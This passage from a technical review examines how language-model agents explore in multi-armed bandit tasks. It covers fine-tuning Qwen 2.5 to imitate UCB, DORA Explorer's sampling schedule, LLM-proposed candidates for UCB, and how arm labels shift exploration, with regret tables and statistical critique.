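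The researchers limited episodes to 50 rounds because of the memory needed to train on long histories. This limit affects the comparison with UCB most, because UCB earns less early, while it explores, and benefits later. It also leaves open whether the trained 2B model would ever correct an early mistake. The researchers tested on new bandits but kept the same number of rounds, and they left changing the number of arms or the reward distribution between training and testing to future work. The model may therefore have learned a habit that suits these episodes, such as trying about five buttons and then settling, rather than a general way to explore.

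## Training Qwen 2.5 to imitate UCB: lower regret, greedier choices

Schmied and colleagues trained and tested their Gemma 2 models on 50-round episodes, so their results could reflect a strategy that only suits short episodes. Chen and colleagues also used 50-round episodes to train Qwen 2.5, but tested it on 300 rounds and on rewards unlike those in training. Training made the 7-billion-parameter (7B) version perform about as well as UCB, including in the longer episodes, but also made it explore much less. In a few episodes, the trained model abandoned the best arm, which it had never done before training.

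### The tasks

The researchers fine-tuned the 3B and 7B versions on bandits with five arms. The prompt contains a summary of the history and an instruction to reason before choosing an arm. Unlike the Gemma 2 prompt, it omits the episode length.

They trained separate agents on two kinds of bandit. In the Gaussian task, each arm's mean reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each reward is that mean plus noise with the same standard deviation, so many rewards are negative. In the Bernoulli task, rewards are 0 or 1, and each arm's chance of a 1 is a random number between 0 and 1.

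The researchers did not train on bandits like the hard instance of the 2024 test, where only the best arm gives a reward more than half the time. A model trained on those could learn to try the arms in turn and stop at the first with an average above 0.5, a strategy that would be useless on other bandits.

In testing, each agent played 64 episodes on each of 15 bandit types. Within each type, all agents and standard rules faced the same 64 bandits.

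### Four training signals

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers took 32,768 histories from episodes played by UCB. For each history, a program wrote a response that calculates every arm's average plus its bonus (with C = 0.5), compares the sums and names the arm with the largest. The model learned to reproduce the whole response, including the arithmetic.

The other three signals use reinforcement learning on reasoning that the model writes itself. They differ in what a choice earns:

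- With raw reward, a choice earns whatever the arm paid.
- With the regret-shaped reward, it earns $(\mu(a_t) - \mu_{\min})/(\mu^* - \mu_{\min})$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the mean of the worst arm. This is 1 for the best arm and 0 for the worst.
- With the UCB-matching reward, it earns 1 if UCB would have pulled the same arm given the same history, and 0 otherwise.

The regret-shaped reward removes luck from training. Suppose the best arm has a mean reward of 1.2, the worst −0.8 and the chosen arm 0.8. The regret-shaped reward for that choice is always 0.8, while the raw reward is negative about a fifth of the time. However, computing the regret-shaped reward requires the true means, so it is only available in simulations.

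With the raw and regret-shaped rewards, a choice also gets credit for what the agent earns later, but each further round counts 5% less than the one before. If a pull reveals an arm that is better by 0.5 per round, the pull gets about 10 in total credit for the discovery, although the real gain over 250 remaining rounds would be 125. These rewards therefore undervalue discoveries whose benefit builds up over many rounds.

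Because UCB's choice depends only on the history so far, the UCB-matching reward does not depend on later rounds. The model can therefore learn to match UCB one round at a time, without working out which earlier pull led to a later reward.

### Results for the 7B model

The table shows the agents that trained on the Gaussian task and then played new Gaussian bandits for 300 rounds. It also gives the number of non-greedy pulls each agent made between rounds 50 and 300, calculated from the published shares of greedy choices after 50 and 300 rounds.

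| Agent | Average reward | Best-arm share | Greedy choices | Non-greedy pulls, rounds 51–300 | Suffix failures from round 150 (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 0 | 25.0% (16) |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 28 | 0% (0) |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 5 | 4.7% (3) |
| Untrained 7B | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 78 | 0% (0) |
| Supervised | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 5 | 6.2% (4) |
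| Raw reward | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 14 | 4.7% (3) |
| Regret-shaped | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 4 | 6.2% (4) |
| UCB-matching | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 2 | 9.4% (6) |

All four signals raised the model's best-arm share, from 63% to 80% with raw reward and to 81–86% with the other three. Suffix failures also rose, from none to between three and six of 64 episodes.

Chen and colleagues also report that the agents trained on UCB's choices match or beat UCB, but this table gives only weak evidence that they beat it. Their lead in average reward is 0.01, and noise in the rewards alone gives that difference a standard error of about 0.01. The researchers also saved each agent at several points in training and kept the version with the lowest regret, which slightly favours the trained agents if the selection used the same bandits as the final scores. The UCB-matching agent's five-point lead in best-arm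 share is more substantial, but that agent also has twice as many suffix failures as UCB.

### Whether training causes early abandonment

The failure counts alone only weakly support the paper's most prominent claim, that training makes agents more likely to give up on the best arm early. Because all agents faced the same bandits, the untrained model and the UCB-matching agent can be compared bandit by bandit. If both were equally likely to fail, the chance that all six failures would be the trained agent's is about 1.6%. The corresponding chance is 6% for the agents with four failures and 12.5% for the raw-reward agent, which had three. All four trained agents failed more often than the untrained model, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because a few difficult bandits may have caused failures in several agents.

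The comparison with UCB is even weaker, since six failures against three could easily be chance. According to the paper's text, the trained agents fail more often than standard algorithms such as UCB, but the raw-reward agent had as many failures as UCB from round 150 and fewer from round 50 (one against two). The counts do show that the trained agents fail less often than Greedy, which failed in 16 episodes.

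The share of greedy choices is much stronger evidence because it is measured over thousands of rounds. After round 50, the untrained model made about 78 non-greedy pulls per episode and the raw-reward agent made 14. The supervised and regret-shaped agents made about as many as UCB, and the UCB-matching agent made fewer than two. An agent that makes so few non-greedy pulls in 250 rounds has little chance of correcting an early mistake.

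The number of best-arm pulls per episode changed in the same way. Before training, it was near the average in most episodes. After training, the episodes split into two groups, as in the 2024 test. The agent almost always pulled the best arm in one group and hardly ever in the other.

So training did reduce exploration, which likely led to some abandonment. But the untrained model is a poor standard for how much exploration is right. It had no suffix failures because it kept pulling many different arms, and an agent that chooses at random would avoid them the same way. From round 51 onwards, it pulled the best arm in only 67% of rounds, compared with 89% for the UCB-matching agent. It too would have to explore far less to overtake that agent in a longer episode.

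### A bonus that stops growing

The UCB-matching agents received no instruction on how to calculate anything, and the reasoning they wrote shows what they settled on. The agent trained on the Gaussian task cites the following score in 98% of its responses:

$$Q_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log (N_t(a)+1)}{N_t(a)}}$$

UCB uses log t instead of log(N + 1), so an arm's bonus grows while the agent ignores that arm. The learned version's bonus depends only on the arm's own pulls, so it stays fixed until the agent pulls the arm again. The next table gives both bonuses for an arm with two pulls and C = 0.5.

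| Round | UCB bonus | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.07 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.31 | 0.37 |

Suppose the best arm has a true mean of 1.2 but has averaged only 0.3 in its two pulls, which happens about one time in ten. Another arm has settled at an average of 0.8. The learned score of the best arm is 0.3 + 0.37 = 0.67. The other arm's score is its average plus a small positive bonus, so it stays above 0.8 and the agent never pulls the best arm again. Under UCB, the best arm's score keeps rising, and if the other arm gets nearly all the pulls in the meantime, UCB returns to the best arm around round 40.

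UCB can also take a very long time to return to an arm. If an arm's only pull was 2 below the leader's average, its bonus has to reach 2 before UCB tries it again, and with C = 0.5 that takes about nine million rounds. This is why UCB itself had three suffix failures in 300 rounds. Between rounds 50 and 300, the bonus for an arm that UCB ignores grows by only 21%. In theory, the growing bonus eventually brings UCB back to every arm, but in a test of this length it does so only for arms that are already close to the leader.

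### Why the learned rule lost log t

Chen and colleagues found the correct UCB formula in responses from early in training, often with wrong arithmetic. They suggest that these mistakes, or a poor choice of C, led to low scores, and that training then discouraged the formula itself.

The choice of C may explain more than the paper suggests. UCB used C = 0.5 in training, but the responses printed in the paper use C = 1. With C = 1, the correct formula gives every arm twice UCB's bonus, while the learned formula comes closer to it. For an arm with two pulls in round 50, UCB's bonus is 0.70, the learned formula with C = 1 gives 0.74, and the correct formula with C = 1 gives 1.40. For an arm with N pulls, the learned bonus with C = 1 is larger than UCB's with C = 0.5 until round (N + 1)⁴, which is round 16 for one pull and round 81 for two.

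The agent trained on the Bernoulli task arrived at an even simpler bonus, C/√N. With C = 1, this equals UCB's bonus for every arm in round 55, just after the training episodes end. By round 300, UCB's bonus is only 19% larger.

Both formulas are therefore reasonable approximations of UCB for an agent that assumes C = 1 and only ever sees 50 rounds. Training may have dropped log t because it helped little in episodes that short. Longer training episodes, or a prompt that states the constant, would test this, but the researchers tried neither.

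The formula is also only a rough description of what the agent does. In one printed response, the model calculates a bonus of 0.549 instead of 0.741 for an arm with two pulls because it omits the square root. The mistake doesn't change the choice there, since the leading arm is about two points ahead. The learned formula predicts the agent's choices better than UCB does, and when the agent departs from the formula, it picks the greedy arm more than 86% of the time.

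*LLMs are Greedy Agents* also uses a fixed bonus in at least some of its training data. The paper defines UCB with log t, but it trained Gemma 2 2B on examples of UCB's reasoning, and the ones it prints calculate the bonus as √(1/N). If the rest of the data did the same, Gemma learned from a rule that can permanently abandon an arm, and its match with "UCB" over 50 rounds would not have revealed this.

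### Why matching UCB mostly rewards greedy choices

UCB explores little after its opening pulls. In the Gaussian task, about eight of its first 50 pulls are non-greedy, but five of those are opening pulls that Greedy also makes, which leaves three or four exploratory pulls. UCB makes about five more in the next 250 rounds, so it chooses greedily in 98% of those rounds.

As Chen and colleagues explain, rewarding agreement with UCB then becomes almost the same as rewarding the choice with the highest average. A small model can easily compare averages but has trouble calculating logarithms and square roots. In later rounds, it can earn nearly all of the available reward without learning when to explore.

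The reward also does not reflect how much a missed pull matters. An agent loses one point for failing to retry the best arm after bad luck, the same as for choosing wrongly between two nearly equal arms. However, the researchers compare each choice with what UCB would do given the agent's own history. If an agent skips an exploratory pull, UCB usually still favours that arm in the next round, and the agent loses another point if it skips it again. This should discourage an agent from refusing to explore while UCB's bonuses still favour exploring. It does not help once an arm has fallen so far behind that UCB would not return to it within the 50 training rounds.

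Only the UCB-matching agent became clearly greedier than UCB. The supervised agent did not become greedier. It calculates UCB's scores explicitly, so its rare exploratory pulls come from the same arithmetic as its greedy ones. It matched UCB's choices more often than the UCB-matching agent did, though both agreed with UCB more than 80% of the time in the first 50 rounds.

### Longer episodes and unfamiliar rewards

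The trained 7B agents kept improving after round 50. The raw-reward agent's best-arm share, for example, rose from 61% after 50 rounds to 80% after 300. The errors in the supervised agent's calculated values jumped in round 51, the first round beyond its training data. Its choices remained good, probably because one arm is usually far enough ahead by then that a small error does not change which score is highest.

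The agents also coped when the researchers increased the noise and the spread of the means together, which keeps the arms equally hard to tell apart. They did poorly when only the noise grew. In those tasks all means lie between 0 and 1, so the best arm leads the second best by only about 0.17 on average, while the variance of the rewards is as high as 5. An agent needs many pulls of each arm to find the best one, and Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the agents' greedy bias. The raw-reward agent, which made the most non-greedy pulls of the four, did slightly better than the others. This supports the concern about greediness more directly than the suffix failures do, because here settling early raised regret.

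Supervised training failed in a different way when the rewards changed. Agents that learned UCB's calculations on the Gaussian task also did well with Bernoulli rewards, which are either 0 or 1, but agents that learned them on the Bernoulli task failed on every Gaussian task. They had only seen averages between 0 and 1 during training, and they made systematic mistakes when adding a bonus to a negative average.

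The fine-tuned agents then often ignored the scores they had calculated. In one Gaussian task with an average reward of zero, the agent chose an arm other than the one it had scored highest in 78% of cases. Lowering all rewards by 1 increased the figure to 89%, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44%. Shifting every reward by the same amount does not change which arm UCB would pull, so the negative numbers caused the difference. This resembles the knowing-doing gap in Gemma 2 27B, but the cause is clearer here. Fine-tuning on a narrow range of numbers had damaged the model's arithmetic and its use of the results.

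The UCB-matching agent trained on the same Bernoulli task still performed well on Gaussian rewards. Its training didn't require it to reproduce a fixed calculation, and picking the arm with the highest average also works with negative rewards.

The paper's introduction states that RL agents transfer to new kinds of bandit more reliably than supervised ones, but the detailed results support this mainly for the UCB-matching agent. The RL agents trained on raw and regret-shaped rewards also became less reliable on unfamiliar distributions, and the supervised agent trained on Gaussian rewards did well everywhere.

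### Why RL raised exploration in one study and lowered it in another

The 7B model's results seem to contradict *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, in which RL fine-tuning raised Gemma 2 2B's action coverage. The results for Chen and colleagues' 3B model, which had the same prompt, tasks and training signals as the 7B model, resolve much of the conflict.

| 3B agent | Average reward | Best-arm share | Greedy choices, first 50 rounds | Greedy choices, all 300 | Suffix failures from round 150 (episodes) |
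|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.43 | 32.7% | 85.9% | 67.8% | 12.5% (8) |
| Supervised | 1.04 | 80.8% | 83.5% | 93.9% | 9.4% (6) |
| Raw reward | 0.69 | 49.1% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 7.8% (5) |
| Regret-shaped | 0.75 | 56.9% | 77.7% | 71.5% | 1.6% (1) |
| UCB-matching | 0.95 | 71.2% | 81.7% | 89.0% | 17.2% (11) |

The untrained 3B model started out greedy, then switched between arms without finding the best one. The untrained 7B model explored heavily at first and narrowed its choices later. Training corrected each model's weakness. All four signals made the 3B model less greedy in the first 50 rounds, and the regret-shaped reward cut that model's suffix failures from eight to one. If training had no effect, a drop that large would occur at most about 2% of the time. The claim that training makes agents more prone to early failure therefore holds for the 7B model but does not generally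 hold for the 3B model.

Like the 3B model, Gemma 2 2B had room to explore more, because before training it settled after trying four of ten arms, whereas the 7B model mostly had room to explore less. The number of arms also matters. On ten-armed bandits, the untrained 7B model's share of best-arm choices stopped rising early. Chen and colleagues conclude that it had committed to a poor arm, but an agent that keeps switching arms could also produce a flat share. The trained agents did better in either case.

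The two studies also gave their models different histories. Gemma 2 2B received a raw history, which it tended to copy, so some of its gain in coverage may reflect less copying. Qwen 2.5 received a summary, which contains no sequence of choices to continue.

Their measures also differ, and an agent can improve on one while getting worse on the other. For example, the greedy algorithm reaches full coverage but often abandons the best arm.

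The training methods may account for some of the remaining difference. The Gemma 2 training penalized large departures from the original model, which may have preserved some of its variety. Chen and colleagues omitted this penalty and discounted later rewards by 5% per round. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* proposes that an agent trained only to maximize reward can still learn to explore if its environment has recurring structure, the agent has a memory, and training can credit a choice for rewards that come much later. A bandit with a history in the prompt provides the structure and the memory, but discounting limits the credit a choice gets for later rewards. A weaker discount and longer training episodes might therefore produce more lasting exploration. Neither study varied the discount or the episode length, and neither trained the same model on both raw and summarized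 histories.

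## Moving part of the exploration outside the model

Fine-tuning builds an exploration rule into the model's weights. Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and gives part of the exploration to an ordinary program. BanditBench tried a partial version, which put UCB's terms in the prompt but left the final choice to the model. Harris and Slivkins tested models separately on two parts of the task: choosing the best action from a given history, and proposing actions for a bandit algorithm to try. The models did worse than a linear regression at choosing but were useful for proposing. Gurjar and colleagues left the task undivided but had a program draw the model's actions, in a method called DORA Explorer. This prevented nearly all suffix failures, though UCB without a language model still had lower regret.

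### Choosing the best action from a history

A model that exploits well could make the greedy choices in epsilon-greedy while a program makes the random pulls. Harris and Slivkins tested exploitation alone by showing the model the rewards of all arms in every past round and asking for a single choice, so it had no need to explore. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes on five-armed tasks without context, but contextual tasks were harder.

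In the numerical version, a screen shows a few numbers between −1 and 1, and each button's expected reward is a linear function of them. The prompt does not mention this relationship, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides it in individual rewards. With one number, two buttons and 50 past rounds, GPT-4 was almost always right. With two numbers and 100 rounds, its accuracy dropped. Histories of thousands of rounds did not fit in the prompt at all, so the researchers tried three ways of shortening them:

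- Keep only the k past rounds whose numbers are closest to the current ones.
- Group the past rounds into clusters and give each button's average reward in each cluster.
- Do the same, but keep only the clusters closest to the current numbers.

With two numbers, two buttons and 4,000 rounds, GPT-4 chose correctly about 80–90% of the time using these methods, or 60–85% when it wrote a chain of thought. Part of the shortfall comes from shortening the prompt. A linear regression can use all 4,000 rounds, but if the prompt kept only the ten closest, even perfect averaging would find the better button only about 80% of the time, because single rewards are so noisy.

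With five numbers, five buttons and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4o did little better than random guessing (20%) when it saw all the clusters. It was right about 50% of the time when it saw the closest rounds and 60% when it saw the closest clusters. Linear regression did much better. Few past rounds in this task resemble the current one. The ten closest are typically within a distance of about 0.57, compared with 0.06 in the smaller task.

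Linear regression has an advantage when rewards are linear, so the researchers also wrote a text-based task with nonlinear rewards. The model reads a description of a room and picks one of five actions. For example, petting a cat earns a higher reward in the evening than in the morning, and a key is valuable only if there is a chest on the table. Linear regression found the best action only 70% of the time, but GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did worse, even with shortened histories.

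The latest version of the paper adds a test on BanditBench's film task, with 200 past rounds and results averaged over 500 users. The table gives the average rating, out of 5, of the films the models chose. Linear regression scored 4.06.

| History in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| Ten closest users | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| Averages for ten clusters | 2.45 | 2.59 |
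| Five closest of 40 clusters | 3.57 | 3.65 |

GPT-5.2 was clearly better than the smaller GPT-5-nano at reading the full history, but GPT-5-nano did just as well once a program had picked out the ten most similar users. Both models did worse with averages over ten clusters, probably because such large groups hide the differences between users.

Harris and Slivkins also tried giving models a code interpreter so that they could run the regression themselves, but this did not help consistently. In one experiment it raised the cost to about $70 and the running time to more than six hours, while their own regressions took seconds at most. They consider the GPT-5 models the most promising at exploitation, but found no setup that consistently matched the regression.

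### Proposing candidates for UCB

A bandit algorithm needs a list of arms short enough to try. If the arms are all possible titles for a paper, UCB cannot pull each one even once. Harris and Slivkins asked a model for a few candidates and ran UCB on those for 1,000 rounds. They scored the set by the expected reward that UCB collected, so the score depends on all the candidates, not just the best one. Adding candidates makes it more likely that one is good, but UCB also has to use more pulls on the others.

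In the film task, each of 943 users is a separate bandit with 1,682 films as arms. Each film's mean reward is the user's rating scaled to between 0 and 1, or an estimate if the user had not rated the film. The table gives the total reward over 1,000 rounds.

| Source of the candidates | 10 films | 19 films |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 735 | 675 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 672 | 678 |
| Random films | 570 | 600 |
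| One random film from each genre | not tested | 617 |

Both models proposed better sets than the random methods. The prompt contained no information about the user, so the models could not tailor their lists, and their advantage may come from knowing which films people generally like. Telling them to ignore popularity made little difference to the rewards. A list of the films with the highest average ratings would have been a stronger comparison. The size of the advantage also depends on how the researchers estimated the missing ratings. With another standard method, Mistral's lead over ten random films fell from 165 to 91.

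In the title task, GPT-4o read a paper's abstract and proposed titles. The reward was the similarity between the proposed title and the real one, measured with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared. All the papers appeared after GPT-4o's training data ended. Averaged over 41 subject categories, GPT-4o scored 0.71 with one candidate and 0.75 with five. It scored 0.29 with five candidates when it was given only the subject category. A search program that chose five titles of other papers scored 0.44.

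With only one candidate, UCB has nothing to choose between, so most of the 0.75 comes from GPT-4o's ability to write a title from an abstract. The search program could not write new titles, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The score also rises only a little when one candidate is outstanding. If one of five titles were better than the others by 0.1, the version of UCB in this test would give it only about 36% of the 1,000 pulls.

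The third task asks open-ended questions, such as what it means to live a fulfilling life, and rewards answers similar to a contrarian one that GPT-4 wrote beforehand. GPT-4o and three smaller models scored about 0.5–0.6, while random points in Sentence-BERT's 384-dimensional embedding space scored below 0.1. But the similarity measure mostly reflects whether two texts share a topic. It gives "war" and "peace" a similarity of 0.61 and "love" and "hate" 0.49, so a score of 0.5–0.6 does not show that a model found the contrarian view.

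In all three tasks, the models proposed candidate actions before seeing any rewards, so they contributed prior knowledge and UCB did all the learning from results. UCB will normally return to a candidate that starts badly, but it can never find a good action that the model left off the list. The models' candidates did much better than random ones in every task, which is good evidence that the models can narrow down a huge set of actions. The tests provide little evidence about whether the models could improve their suggestions after seeing rewards.

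### How DORA Explorer draws an action

DORA Explorer (Diversity-Oriented Ranking of Actions), released in April 2026, uses the model in every round. The model lists possible actions, and a program draws one at random, with probabilities that depend on the likelihood the model assigns to each.

For each candidate, the program takes the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. It calculates their mean and variance, then rescales both across the candidates so that they run from 0 to 1. The score of candidate a is

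$$s_a = 0.8\,\tilde\mu(a) - 0.2\,\tilde\sigma^2(a)$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is the rescaled mean and $\tilde\sigma^2$ the rescaled variance. A candidate scores well if the model finds its words likely and none of them is much less likely than the rest. The program then draws candidate a with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{\lambda s_b}}$$

At λ = 0, all candidates are equally likely. As λ grows, the draw concentrates on the highest score. In the bandit tasks, λ rises from 0 to 40 during the episode:

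$$\lambda(t) = 40 \cdot \frac{e^{5t/T} - 1}{e^5 - 1}$$

The next table shows the effect over 200 rounds, for a candidate that scores 0.5 more than each of four others.

| Round | λ | Probability of the leading candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.7 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 53% |
| 150 | 11.3 | 99% |
| 200 | 40 | almost 100% |

In the first quarter of the episode, the highest-scoring candidate is at most about twice as likely to be chosen as the lowest. If the model lists all five buttons, the agent will therefore try each one several times, whatever their scores. The schedule depends only on the round number, so the program needs the episode's length in advance.

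The model also gets help with the arithmetic. Gurjar and colleagues note that the aids in BanditBench rely on statistics from an algorithm, but their own bandit prompt contains a summarized history.

### Regret compared with standard rules

The main test uses the hard instance from 2024, with five arms and a gap of 0.2. The table shows results over 200 rounds, based on 20 episodes for each language-model agent and 1,000 for each standard rule.

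| Agent | Regret | Best-arm share | Suffix failures, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 13.7 | 66% | 2% |
| Thompson sampling | 17.6 | 56% | 0.2% |
| Greedy | 20.3 | 49% | 47% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 22.4 | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 36.0 | 10% | 90% |
| Llama, temperature 0.7 | 36.0 | 10% | 90% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 38.4 | 4% | 95% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 28.5 | 30% | 25% |
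| Llama, temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 21.7 | 51% | 10% |
| Llama with DORA | 15.3 | 62% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with DORA | 14.7 | 63% | 0% |

An agent that picked buttons at random would have a regret of 32. Llama's regret was higher than that at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1 because it stayed with a weaker button in most episodes. DORA cut Llama's regret by more than half. Even with no failures in 20 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

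DORA's lead over Thompson sampling is less certain. Gurjar and colleagues also published a regret of 16.6 for Llama with DORA on the same task, apparently over the same number of rounds, which suggests that the result varies between sets of runs. They also chose DORA's settings on this task, keeping the best of six weightings of mean and variance, which gave regrets between 15.3 and 19.3. Letting λ rise earlier in the episode would have lowered regret further, to 13.8, but they rejected that schedule because one of its 20 episodes had a suffix failure. Over 500 rounds, both UCB and Thompson sampling did better than DORA.

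The comparison with epsilon-greedy means little because the version tested barely explores. Its rate of random pulls starts at 10% and shrinks by 1% after each round, which adds up to fewer than nine random pulls in 200 rounds.

A harder test with nine arms and 500 rounds shows the drawback of exploring on a fixed schedule. Llama had a regret of 131 at temperature 0 and 46 with DORA, compared with 47 for Greedy, 43 for Thompson sampling and 31 for UCB. DORA abandoned the best arm in only one of 20 episodes, while Greedy did so in 52%, but their regret was almost the same. The arms' means range from 0.1 to 0.6, and in the early rounds DORA pulls the worst arms nearly as often as the good ones. Pulling arms uniformly in the first quarter alone would add 29 to the regret.

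### Why a higher temperature is a poor substitute

Raising the temperature can make a model explore by adding randomness to its choice of words, but a confident model keeps giving the same answer until the temperature is quite high. Suppose "blue" is 10,000 times as likely as "green" at temperature 1. The ratio is still about 460 at temperature 1.5 and 100 at temperature 2. Llama's results at temperature 0.7 were the same as at 0. The temperature also applies to words that have to follow a fixed format, and at higher settings Llama gave more answers that named no valid button.

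Even if the temperature affected only the choice of arm, it would add the wrong kind of randomness. The classic version, called Boltzmann or softmax exploration, chooses each arm with a probability that grows with its average reward:

$$p(a) \propto e^{\hat\mu_a/\tau}$$

Here $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average so far and τ is the temperature. As *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) explains, the rule is greedy at τ = 0 and approaches uniform choice as τ grows. It has the same form as DORA's draw, with the average in place of the score and 1/τ in place of λ.

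For example, suppose arm A has averaged 0.5 over 100 pulls, arm B 0.3 over 100 pulls, and arm C 0.3 over only two. B is almost certainly worse than A, but C could easily be better. With τ = 0.1, Boltzmann exploration gives B and C the same probability, 11% each. UCB with an exploration constant of 0.5 scores A at 0.62, B at 0.42 and C at 1.12, so it pulls C. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) identifies the failure to account for how uncertain each average is as the central weakness of Boltzmann exploration. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) calls both Boltzmann exploration and epsilon-greedy "undirected" for this reason.

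At a fixed temperature, the agent keeps pulling B forever. Lowering the temperature over time does not reliably solve this, because the agent can settle on the wrong arm if the temperature falls too fast. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) describes a known two-armed example in which regret grows linearly if 1/τ always exceeds 2 log t. The same paper explains that Boltzmann exploration is equivalent to adding random noise to each arm's average and pulling the arm with the highest total. If the size of the noise depends on how often the agent has pulled each arm, regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

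A language model's temperature is even less closely tied to the evidence than this rule is, because it acts on the model's word probabilities and not directly on the averages. The schedule that lowered temperature from 2 to 0 reduced Llama's regret to 21.7, close to Greedy's. It did not reduce regret for Qwen 2.5 7B, which stayed at 36.0 with suffix failures in 90% of episodes.

### Text games, where the clock fails

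Gurjar and colleagues also tested DORA on text adventures, which have no short, fixed list of actions. In TextWorld, for example, the player has to find and prepare the ingredients of a recipe. How much the player needs to explore depends on the situation, and DORA with the fixed schedule scored only 6–21 out of 100 across three models. In the version they recommend, the model decides at each step whether it is stuck or unsure. If so, it lists several actions, the program removes those already tried in the same situation, and the model sets λ itself.

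This version raised Qwen 2.5 7B's TextWorld score from 29 to 45 and Mistral Small 22B's from 62 to 74. Llama's score rose from 41 to 50, but the standard error of about 7 makes that gain uncertain. Higher temperatures mostly lowered scores, and Mistral's fell from 60 at temperature 0 to 6 at temperature 1.

When Qwen produced candidates the same way but the choice among them was random, its score fell to 15, below its score without DORA. Variety alone was therefore not enough, and the model's own judgement of its candidates also contributed. The bandit experiments have no similar control. One option would be a program that applies the same λ schedule to the average rewards in the summary, without a language model. If it did as well as DORA, Llama's probabilities would add nothing beyond the averages already in its prompt.

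### Whether the exploration belongs to the model

The missing control bears on the objection that in hybrids of this kind, the system explores but the model does not. DORA leaves Llama's weights unchanged, and without the program Llama goes back to abandoning the best arm in 90% of episodes. In the bandit version, the schedule decides how much to explore, and the model only has to rank the best button first. If the best button led by 0.5 throughout the episode, the schedule would give it about 60% of all pulls, close to the 62% that Llama achieved. In the experiments with proposed candidates, UCB alone decides when to return to an option.

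The usual reply is that users care about the whole system, not which part of it explores. Engineers already build systems this way. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers that combine the two. In some, a bandit algorithm makes decisions for a language model, such as which prompt or tool to use. In others, a language model supplies part of a bandit algorithm, such as its list of arms or a prediction of rewards.

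For a user, this reply is convincing, but if only the whole system matters, the right comparison is with the best system that has no language model. On ordinary bandits, UCB had lower regret than DORA in every comparison that Gurjar and colleagues published, and it needs no model calls. Linear regression likewise beat the models at exploitation. The case for a hybrid is strongest when there are too many actions to list, because UCB then needs something else to propose candidates.

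The reply also does not help someone who wants to know what the model itself has learned. DORA's low regret does not predict how Llama would explore in a product without the program, or in a task of unknown length.

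## Renaming the arms: how labels and the sign of rewards change exploration

When a language model chooses the arms itself instead of proposing candidates for UCB, its choices depend on both its prior knowledge and what it learns from rewards. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much prior knowledge can override that learning by changing only the names of the arms. Some models had almost no regret when the names were helpful, but misleading names often kept them on the worst of three arms until the end. These models also explored much more when the rewards were negative.

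### The semantic bandit

UCB would play the same way if someone renamed the arms, but a language model may not. Austin and colleagues therefore define a semantic bandit as an ordinary bandit plus the arms' labels and the prompt's scenario. Their scenarios are a plain bandit problem, a farmer choosing a field and a website recommending clothes.

Each task has three arms with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and an episode lasts ten rounds. In the main results the rewards have no noise, so an arm pays the same amount every time. The researchers used four kinds of label:

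- Random strings, such as "f4tjo5", serve as a control.
- Sentiment words are positive, neutral or negative, such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful".
- Ranks are "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward".
- Real-world descriptions let the model guess the rewards from general knowledge. The fields are "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert". For a user in a cold climate, the clothes might be a flannel shirt, a midweight T-shirt and a tank top.

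Helpful labels match the order of the rewards. For the misleading labels, the researchers swapped the labels of the best and worst arms. The prompt follows the one that worked for GPT-4 in 2024 and includes a summarized history.

The experiments used two open models, OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 32B, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with ten episodes per condition. The open models could use at most 150 tokens for reasoning, while Gemini had no limit, so differences between Gemini and the open models may partly reflect reasoning length.

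### Regret with helpful and misleading labels

The scores are normalized regret, which is 0 for always pulling the best arm and 1 for always pulling the worst. Always pulling the middle arm gives 0.5, as does random choice on average. The first figure in each cell is for helpful labels and the second for misleading ones.

| Labels and scenario | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
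| Ranks, bandit | 0.04, 0.79 | 0.00, 0.79 | 0.13, 0.27 |
| Ranks, farm | 0.03, 0.91 | 0.03, 0.71 | 0.15, 0.17 |
| Ranks, clothing | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.01, 0.90 | 0.15, 0.22 |
| Real-world, farm | 0.01, 0.97 | 0.10, 0.28 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| Real-world, clothing | 0.07, 0.91 | 0.04, 0.86 | 0.07, 0.56 |
| Sentiment, bandit | 0.28, 0.51 | 0.09, 0.29 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| Sentiment, farm | 0.43, 0.55 | 0.14, 0.29 | 0.15, 0.15 |
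| Sentiment, clothing | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.34 | 0.15, 0.15 |

With random strings, Gemini scored 0.15 in all three scenarios and Qwen3 scored 0.15 or 0.16, as good as UCB's 0.15. OLMo scored 0.29 in the bandit scenario and 0.47 in the other two.

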